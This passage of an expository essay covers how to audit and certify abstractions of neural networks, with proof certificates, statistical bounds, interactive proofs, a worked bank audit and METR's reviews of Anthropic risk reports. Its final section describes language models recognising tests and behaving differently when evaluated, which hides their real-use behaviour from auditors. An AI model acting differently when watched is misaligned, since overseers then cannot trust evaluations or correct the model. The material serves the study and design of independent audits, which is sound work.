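Adding the first two inequalities gives $2x \le 4$, which contradicts the third. The proof for this case is the list of numbers to multiply the inequalities by before adding them. Finding these multipliers may take a large, complicated solver that rounds its numbers, but a short program can check them with exact fractions. The program must also confirm that the cases cover the whole domain. Marabou, another neural network verifier, can produce proofs of this kind.

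Such proofs protect against errors in the search, whether from rounding inside the solver or from bugs. They would not have exposed the false certificates that Murray found, because a valid proof about exact arithmetic does not account for rounding in the deployed network. The statement being proved has to cover that rounding. Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs for any input within $\varepsilon$, and adds that bound to the lead required for a certificate. The new certifier rejects every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample.

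Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid most rounding by using weights that are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. If the sums inside the network stay small enough, 32-bit arithmetic gives exact results whatever order the terms are added in. The method works for networks designed with such weights, but training rarely produces them.

Both cases still require some trust. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that issues the certificates. The exactness proofs for the written networks assume standard rounding, and some common settings that speed up graphics chips break that assumption.

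### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which can seem to rule out self-certification, is about formal theories, meaning sets of axioms and rules of proof. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof that it is consistent is worthless as evidence.

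When a neural network and its domain are finite, an outside program can in principle compare the network with its abstraction on every input. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a calculation, because an abstraction such as an automaton or a barrier function is not a theory and does not have to prove anything about itself. One of the networks in *Spec2Weights* chooses a route for each of about 4.3 billion internet addresses. Its rules depend on only part of the address, so checking about a million patterns was enough to prove it right on all of them, in 23 seconds.

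A Lean proof about infinitely many states depends on the consistency of Lean's logic, which Lean cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A stronger theory could prove it, but we would then have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. The theorem would be a direct obstacle if a checker had to prove, in its own logic, that it accepts only true claims, because that would imply that its logic is consistent. Using Lean to check one barrier function does not require such a proof, and the false certificates described here all had more ordinary causes than an inconsistent logic.

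### What people still have to write

These methods remove people from much of the writing, but not from deciding what to prove or what to trust.

| Work | Written by a program | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Abstractions* | the network that serves as the abstraction | the system's equations, the region, the error limit, and the starting and dangerous states |
| *LLM2Cert* | controllers, barrier functions and proofs of individual conditions | the problems and the choice of solvers |
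| Gu and colleagues | rules for each operation | definitions of the operations, the form of the limits, the verifier, and hand checks of three operations |
| *Spec2Weights* | the networks' weights | the rules that the main networks had to follow, and their domains |
| Murray | much of the Rocq proof and the certifier's code, with AI tools | direction, and an audit of the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements |

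People therefore now mostly write the specification and the checker. This can save a lot of work, because both can be reused. For example, one proof of the theorem about barrier functions supported certificates for 45 different safety problems. Murray's project went further by using AI tools to help develop the theory as well as the proofs. Rocq checked the proofs, but Murray still had to read the definitions and theorem statements to make sure they meant what they were supposed to.

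This division of labor works best when people can state the property exactly, such as staying out of a region or following a tax schedule. The specification for the certified circuits in small image networks was also exact, a numerical limit on the difference between two scores. There is no accepted formal definition for a claim such as "this feature represents deception". A language model could write one and prove that a network satisfies it, but a person would still have to judge the definition.

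## How an independent audit could be designed

An auditor who reruns the builder's checker on the builder's data may catch a bug or a false report, but will repeat any wrong assumption behind the check. Finding wrong assumptions takes independence in four respects:

- The auditor chooses the test inputs. The network for email addresses passed 2,000 tests from the people who had trained it, and still accepted 25.net.
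- The auditor uses data and models that the builder did not use. A second language model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.
- The auditor can propose abstractions outside the builder's hypothesis class. In the coloured-digit study, no choice among the candidates could have produced a network with a bypass.
- The auditor can run the target model. Outputs are enough to test a claim about outputs, but a claim about internal variables requires access to those variables and permission to change them.

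METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations of the model. The report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

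### The price of using data twice

Suppose an abstraction disagrees with the target model on a share $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent random inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, its true error $e$ satisfies

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012. An abstraction that is wrong on 3% of the sample is therefore wrong on at most 4.2% of all inputs.

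This holds for a single abstraction that the builder fixed before drawing the inputs. If the builder tries $M$ abstractions on the same inputs and keeps the best, it may have won by luck. The remedy is to allow each one a failure probability of only $\delta/M$, so that the total is still at most $\delta$. The margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

| Abstractions the builder could have chosen | Margin with 10,000 inputs |
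|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 1 million | 0.029 |
| Every automaton with up to 20 states and two symbols (about $10^{58}$) | 0.083 |

The correction for choosing among $M$ abstractions is small because it grows only with the logarithm of $M$. A program can derive an automaton from 10,000 random strings and certify it on the same strings, provided that someone set the limit of 20 states before looking at them. It can also choose among a million abstractions without new data if someone listed them all before collecting the original data.

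Holding data back removes the need for a list of candidates. If the builder derives the abstraction from 8,000 inputs and tests only the final choice on the other 2,000, the margin is 0.027, slightly smaller than the 0.029 for a million candidates. The 2,000 inputs can be used for only one test, because if the builder revises the abstraction after seeing the score, the new abstraction depends on them.

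*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to infinite hypothesis classes. Before seeing the data, the builder chooses a probability distribution $P$ over abstractions, called the prior. After seeing the data, the builder may choose any other distribution $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[e(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat{e}(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

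The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far the data have moved the builder's distribution $Q$ from the prior $P$. If $P$ gives a million abstractions equal probability and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the margin with 10,000 inputs is 0.033. If 1,000 of them fit about equally well and $Q$ is spread evenly over those 1,000, the margin falls to 0.028. The bound then applies to the average error of abstractions drawn at random from $Q$, not to the error of any particular one.

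Researchers call this kind of learning "self-certified" because the same data serve for both learning and certification. The bound is valid without held-out data, but it assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution that matters and that nobody adjusted the prior after looking at them. An auditor can enforce the second condition by having the builder register the prior before the auditor draws the data. Choosing the distribution still requires a judgement about where people will use the model.

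### Repeating the whole derivation

A bound can be mathematically correct even when the program that applies it has a flaw, such as test data leaking into training. An auditor can check for such flaws by repeating the entire procedure many times and counting how often its certificates fail.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, did this for gates that decide when a language model should answer a question. Each gate uses a probe of the model's internal state, and its certificate guarantees with 95% confidence that the gate lets through at most 15% of false-premise questions. For each of four models, Wagner randomly divided the questions 100 times into sets for training the probe, choosing a threshold, certifying the gate and testing it. Depending on the model, the procedure certified the gate in 45 to 55 of the 100 runs, and 0% to 3.8% of the certified gates exceeded the 15% limit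 on the test questions.

A different experiment set separate limits on answers to unanswerable questions and on wrong answers. For the smallest model, the procedure issued only 18 certificates in 100 runs, and one of them failed on wrong answers. Wagner reasonably considers this consistent with the 5% allowance, but 18 certificates are too few to show much. Even if the runs were independent, a procedure whose certificates failed 20% of the time would have a 10% chance of producing at most one failure in 18.

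The allowance also applies to all attempts, including those that don't end in a certificate. If a procedure makes 100 attempts and issues 18 certificates, five of the 18 could be false without breaking a 95% guarantee. In the worst case, a builder who tests 100 worthless abstractions and submits only those that pass could have about five certificates, all false. An auditor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts. Wagner similarly warns about trying several limits and reporting the one that the gate met.

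Repetition matters even more when a language model derives the abstraction, because its output varies from run to run. Haklay and colleagues used their agent to produce 15 groupings of attention heads for each circuit. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 in the weight-swapping test, but the best one scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human experts' grouping. Someone who saw only the best run would conclude that the agent had outscored the experts.

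Rerunning a procedure on the same pool of data cannot show whether the pool is representative. Wagner's 100 runs all drew on the same questions, so they are evidence about the procedure but not about questions from other sources.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

Auditors can also test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know, such as networks made by compiling a program directly into weights. In *Spec2Weights*, language models similarly wrote weights to match a rule, and a proof could then confirm that the network followed the rule exactly.

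Another way is to train a network on examples of the algorithm, but the network may not learn it. The partition method did well on the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark, but the network trained on email addresses and the transformer trained on balanced parentheses had not learned the intended languages. An audit that compared extracted descriptions with the intended algorithm would penalize a method for describing such a network faithfully.

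Published explanations by human researchers are an even less reliable answer key. One circuit that Haklay and colleagues studied tracks which object is in which box. Their agent and a simpler one-step system both found several attention heads that did not consistently behave as the published account described. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this task without any experimental results, its answer was much like the published algorithm. They point out that researchers have studied only a few such tasks in depth, so there are not many plausible answers. A benchmark for language-model agents should therefore use new algorithms that the agents could not have read about.

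An auditor can measure how often a check misses errors by planting some. *Spec2Weights* did this for random tests by altering weights, and Chen did it for a statistical test by planting a shortcut.

Failure on planted networks is strong evidence against a method, but success is only moderate evidence for it, because it may not carry over to ordinary networks. Compiled networks tend to store each variable separately, as the coloured-digit networks also did, while a trained language model may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes. People can also plant only algorithms they can write down, so the right abstraction is probably in the hypothesis class. That assumption is the one most likely to fail for a network that nobody understands.

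### A weak verifier and a strong prover

An auditor usually has less computing power and less knowledge of the network than the builder. *Interactive proofs*, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, are designed for this situation. A powerful but untrusted *prover* makes a claim, and a weaker *verifier* asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard requirements. The proof is *complete* if an honest prover can, with high probability, convince the verifier of any true claim. It is *sound* if every prover has only a low probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

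Suppose a model outputs $x$ XOR $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are bits, and a builder proposes the rule $x$ OR $y$. They disagree only when both bits are 1, so the product $xy$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The number of disagreements is the sum of $xy$ over the four possible inputs, which is 1. The *sum-check protocol* lets a verifier confirm such a total without adding up the terms:

| Step | Honest prover, claiming 1 disagreement | Dishonest prover, claiming 0 |
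|---|---|---|
| The prover sums over $y$ and sends a formula in $x$ | $x$ | 0 |
| The verifier adds its values at $x=0$ and $x=1$ | $0+1=1$, as claimed | $0+0=0$, as claimed |
| The verifier picks a random number, here $x=5$ | The formula gives 5 | The formula gives 0 |
| The prover sends a formula in $y$ for $x=5$ | $5y$ | 0 |
| The verifier adds its values at $y=0$ and $y=1$ | $0+5=5$, as before | $0+0=0$, as before |
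| The verifier picks $y=3$ and calculates $xy$ itself | 15 matches $5y$, so it accepts | 15 does not match 0, so it rejects |

The graphs of a false formula and the true one are different straight lines, so they meet in at most one point. A lie goes undetected in a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point. If the verifier picks from about a million numbers, using arithmetic modulo a large prime, the chance that a lie goes undetected through both rounds is about two in a million.

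A network with 300 input bits has about $10^{90}$ possible inputs but would need only 300 rounds, so a verifier could in principle confirm exact fidelity over a domain far too large to enumerate. However, the honest prover may still have to add up all $10^{90}$ terms. The verifier also has to calculate the disagreement at points such as $x=5$. Because the network accepts only bits, running it as a black box is not enough, and someone must write the whole network as a polynomial.

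*Doubly efficient* proofs limit the prover's work as well as the verifier's. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents such proofs for computations that use an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings the verifier cannot inspect, such as human judgement or a database. The method uses a single prover, whereas earlier proposals relied on debate between two models, which requires them to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. Other researchers had already proved that no such method can work for every computation, since the result may depend on every oracle answer being right, and the verifier would then have to check them all.

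Their solution is to require more structure. A computation is *robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier then needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ queries as spot checks, and the prover separately proves that it carried out the rest of the computation correctly. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough, because an error anywhere in the polynomial affects its values almost everywhere.

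In an audit, the target model could be the oracle. Suppose a builder claims a fidelity of at least 0.90 over a million runs, and the measured value is 0.95. Changing 1% of the runs would move the measured value by at most 0.01, leaving it above 0.90, so the claim is robust. A claim of exact agreement would not be robust, because a single run can refute it. The auditor could check a simple average just as well by sampling runs. The proofs would be more useful for checking a long analysis whose result does not depend on a few individual runs.

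*Self-proving models* apply interactive proofs to a trained model's answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a fixed, human-written verifier that questions the model about each answer. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, but researchers measure the model's ability to prove its answers only on a distribution of inputs. A badly trained model therefore leaves true answers unproved but does not get false ones accepted. Interactive proofs can also reduce the need to trust verification software. For example, *iSMC* (2026) is a model checker with interactive certification.

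Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier too. In their example, a powerful model writes code for a task that people have described partly in ordinary language, and a weaker trusted model learns from labelled examples how to query the powerful one. This requires no formal specification, which makes it attractive for claims such as "this feature represents deception", but soundness then has to be measured. A verifier with a low average error may still accept some bad code, so the researchers would ideally minimise its worst-case error. They also prove that, in an earlier protocol where the prover sends a single message, an equilibrium of the training game need not be a valid proof system. Planted networks could supply the labelled examples for a verifier of abstractions, but the verifier would inherit the limitations of those networks.

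Proofs can also reduce the amount of data an auditor needs. Reusing data requires a larger sample when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, as in training by gradient descent, because nobody can list the questions in advance. According to Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, answering $k$ such questions takes a learner roughly $\sqrt{k}$ samples, up to a constant factor. Their certificate is the learner's list of answers. If the algorithm makes no random choices, the answers determine all the questions, so publishing the list fixes the questions before the auditor draws any data. The auditor can then check every answer with one batch of samples, whose size grows only with $\ln k$. Checking a million answers to within 0.01 takes about 87,500 samples, less than five times the 18,445 needed for one.

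Any auditor can check the certificate against their own data. If it passes, the result is as valid for that auditor as if they had run the algorithm themselves, even if the builder used different data or cheated. The auditor still has to simulate the algorithm, so the method saves data but not computing time. Ngo and Kim describe a version that protects the privacy of the auditor's samples, which would help an auditor keep a test set confidential.

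| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly efficient proofs | The prover carried out the computation correctly | A robust computation or a low-degree oracle; in the most efficient versions, a cheating prover with limited computing power |
| Self-proving models | The verifier rarely accepts a false answer from any prover | People have written a correct verifier for the right property |
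| Neural interactive proofs | Few errors on inputs and provers like those in training | Correct labels and a verifier that generalises |
| Statistical certificates | The result is as valid on the auditor's data as if the auditor had run the algorithm | Independent samples and an algorithm that uses only estimated averages; for some randomised algorithms, cryptographic assumptions |

All four methods verify a claim that someone has already stated or illustrated with labelled examples. They can make it safe to accept work from an untrusted builder, but they do not generate competing abstractions.

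### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a bank uses a small network to decide when to lock an account. The network reads a series of login events of four kinds, such as a wrong password or a logout, with the number of seconds since the previous event. From 10,000 logged sessions, a program has derived a four-state automaton that locks the account after three wrong passwords in a row. The automaton ignores the timing, and it agrees with the network on every logged session. An audit of this invented case could go as follows:

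1. *State the claims.* The bank wants to know whether the automaton predicts the network's decisions in ordinary use, and whether an attacker can enter three wrong passwords in a row without triggering a lock. Before testing, the auditor sets a limit of 1% disagreement for ordinary use and allows no exceptions for the attacker.
2. *Freeze the evidence.* The builder hands over the automaton, a record of earlier attempts, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the network's weights. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint.
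3. *Test on fresh data.* The auditor draws 10,000 sessions from the following month and finds no disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 1.2%, which is too high to pass. An exact binomial calculation, which is much tighter for rare errors, gives 0.03%.
4. *Enumerate where possible.* With one second between events, there are 1,398,101 possible sessions of up to ten events. The network and the automaton agree on all of them.
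5. *Repeat the derivation.* The builder's program returns the same automaton from 20 new samples of logs, so the result was not an accident of one sample.
6. *Propose rivals from outside the hypothesis class.* So far, no test has deliberately varied the timing. The auditor suggests that the network might count only wrong passwords from the past minute. Customers usually retype a password within seconds, so this rule also fits the logs. The auditor runs a session with three wrong passwords, each 40 seconds after the last, and the network does not lock the account.
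7. *Measure how much the audit misses.* A colleague trains 40 similar networks with planted exceptions, and the auditor examines them without knowing what the exceptions are. If the auditor finds 36, the observed miss rate is 10%, and with 95% confidence the true rate for such exceptions is at most 21%.

The automaton predicts ordinary use well, but it doesn't correctly describe what an attacker can do. A session with three events shows this failure, and anyone with the network can rerun it. The automaton did extremely well in steps 3 to 5, and making those steps ten times larger would probably not have changed that, because the logs contained almost no slow guessing and the enumeration contained none.

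The builder can add timing to the hypothesis class and submit a new abstraction. The auditor should then draw new sessions, since the builder has seen the earlier results. Allowing each of the two attempts a 2.5% chance of a false pass would keep the total at 5%.

Step 6 depends most on the auditor's imagination. If nobody had thought of timing, the automaton would have passed. Step 7 gives some idea of how often that happens, but only for the kinds of exception the colleague thought of. The auditor could ask a language model to suggest more rivals, preferably one whose errors are only weakly correlated with those of whatever produced the original abstraction.

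### Access and withheld evidence

The bank in the example can give the auditor its network. An auditor of a commercial language model usually depends on the developer for access, and may not be sure which model is answering. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which the provider commits to a model, then gives a cryptographic proof that a particular response came from it.

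Provable inference lets a provider prove which model produced a response. This protects an audit against substitution of another model, but it is not evidence about the abstraction. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so proving 10,000 test responses would take as much compute as generating 700,000 to 950,000. To reduce this, the provider could commit to all its responses first, then prove 300 that the auditor picks at random. If another model had written at least 1% of the responses, this check would have at least a 95% chance of revealing it.

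Developers may also withhold evidence from the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, assessing the company's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it did neither. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report, so outside readers cannot check the review against everything the reviewers saw.

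METR has since had much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The results included METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

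Better access probably made METR's judgement more reliable, but it left readers with less of the supporting evidence. The assessment is not a certificate in the strict sense, because nobody outside the two organisations can check it without trusting them. Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

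An auditor who relies on confidential evidence can still disagree with the developer. METR also drew on non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cryptography could partly resolve the conflict between secrecy and checking. Hammond and Adam-Day include protocols for *zero-knowledge* proofs, which show a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle prove that an abstraction matches a secret network on a stated set of inputs without revealing the network. But the claim must be precise, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". A proof could confirm the figures in such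 evidence but couldn't show which interpretation is right.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. An audit of an abstraction could therefore measure behaviour that differs from the model's behaviour in real use. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten test inputs as tests and behaves on those exactly as the abstraction predicts, but departs from the abstraction on 2% of all other inputs. The audit would measure a disagreement rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate, and a larger sample of similar tests would not correct the error.

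A network with fixed weights and settings computes the same output probabilities whenever it receives exactly the same input, apart from small numerical differences. It can distinguish a test from ordinary use only if the inputs differ. The most reliable way to prevent this is to replay recorded inputs from ordinary use, including all the context the model would normally receive. When auditors have to write their own inputs, they can train a classifier to distinguish them from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, a capable model can probably do so too. Failure is weaker evidence that the model can't, because it may detect differences that the classifier misses.

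Replay is harder for agents that use tools. Once an agent takes an action that is not in the recording, the auditor has to simulate what happens next, and a mistake in the simulation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The auditor could let the agent act on real systems instead, but then any harmful action would have real consequences.
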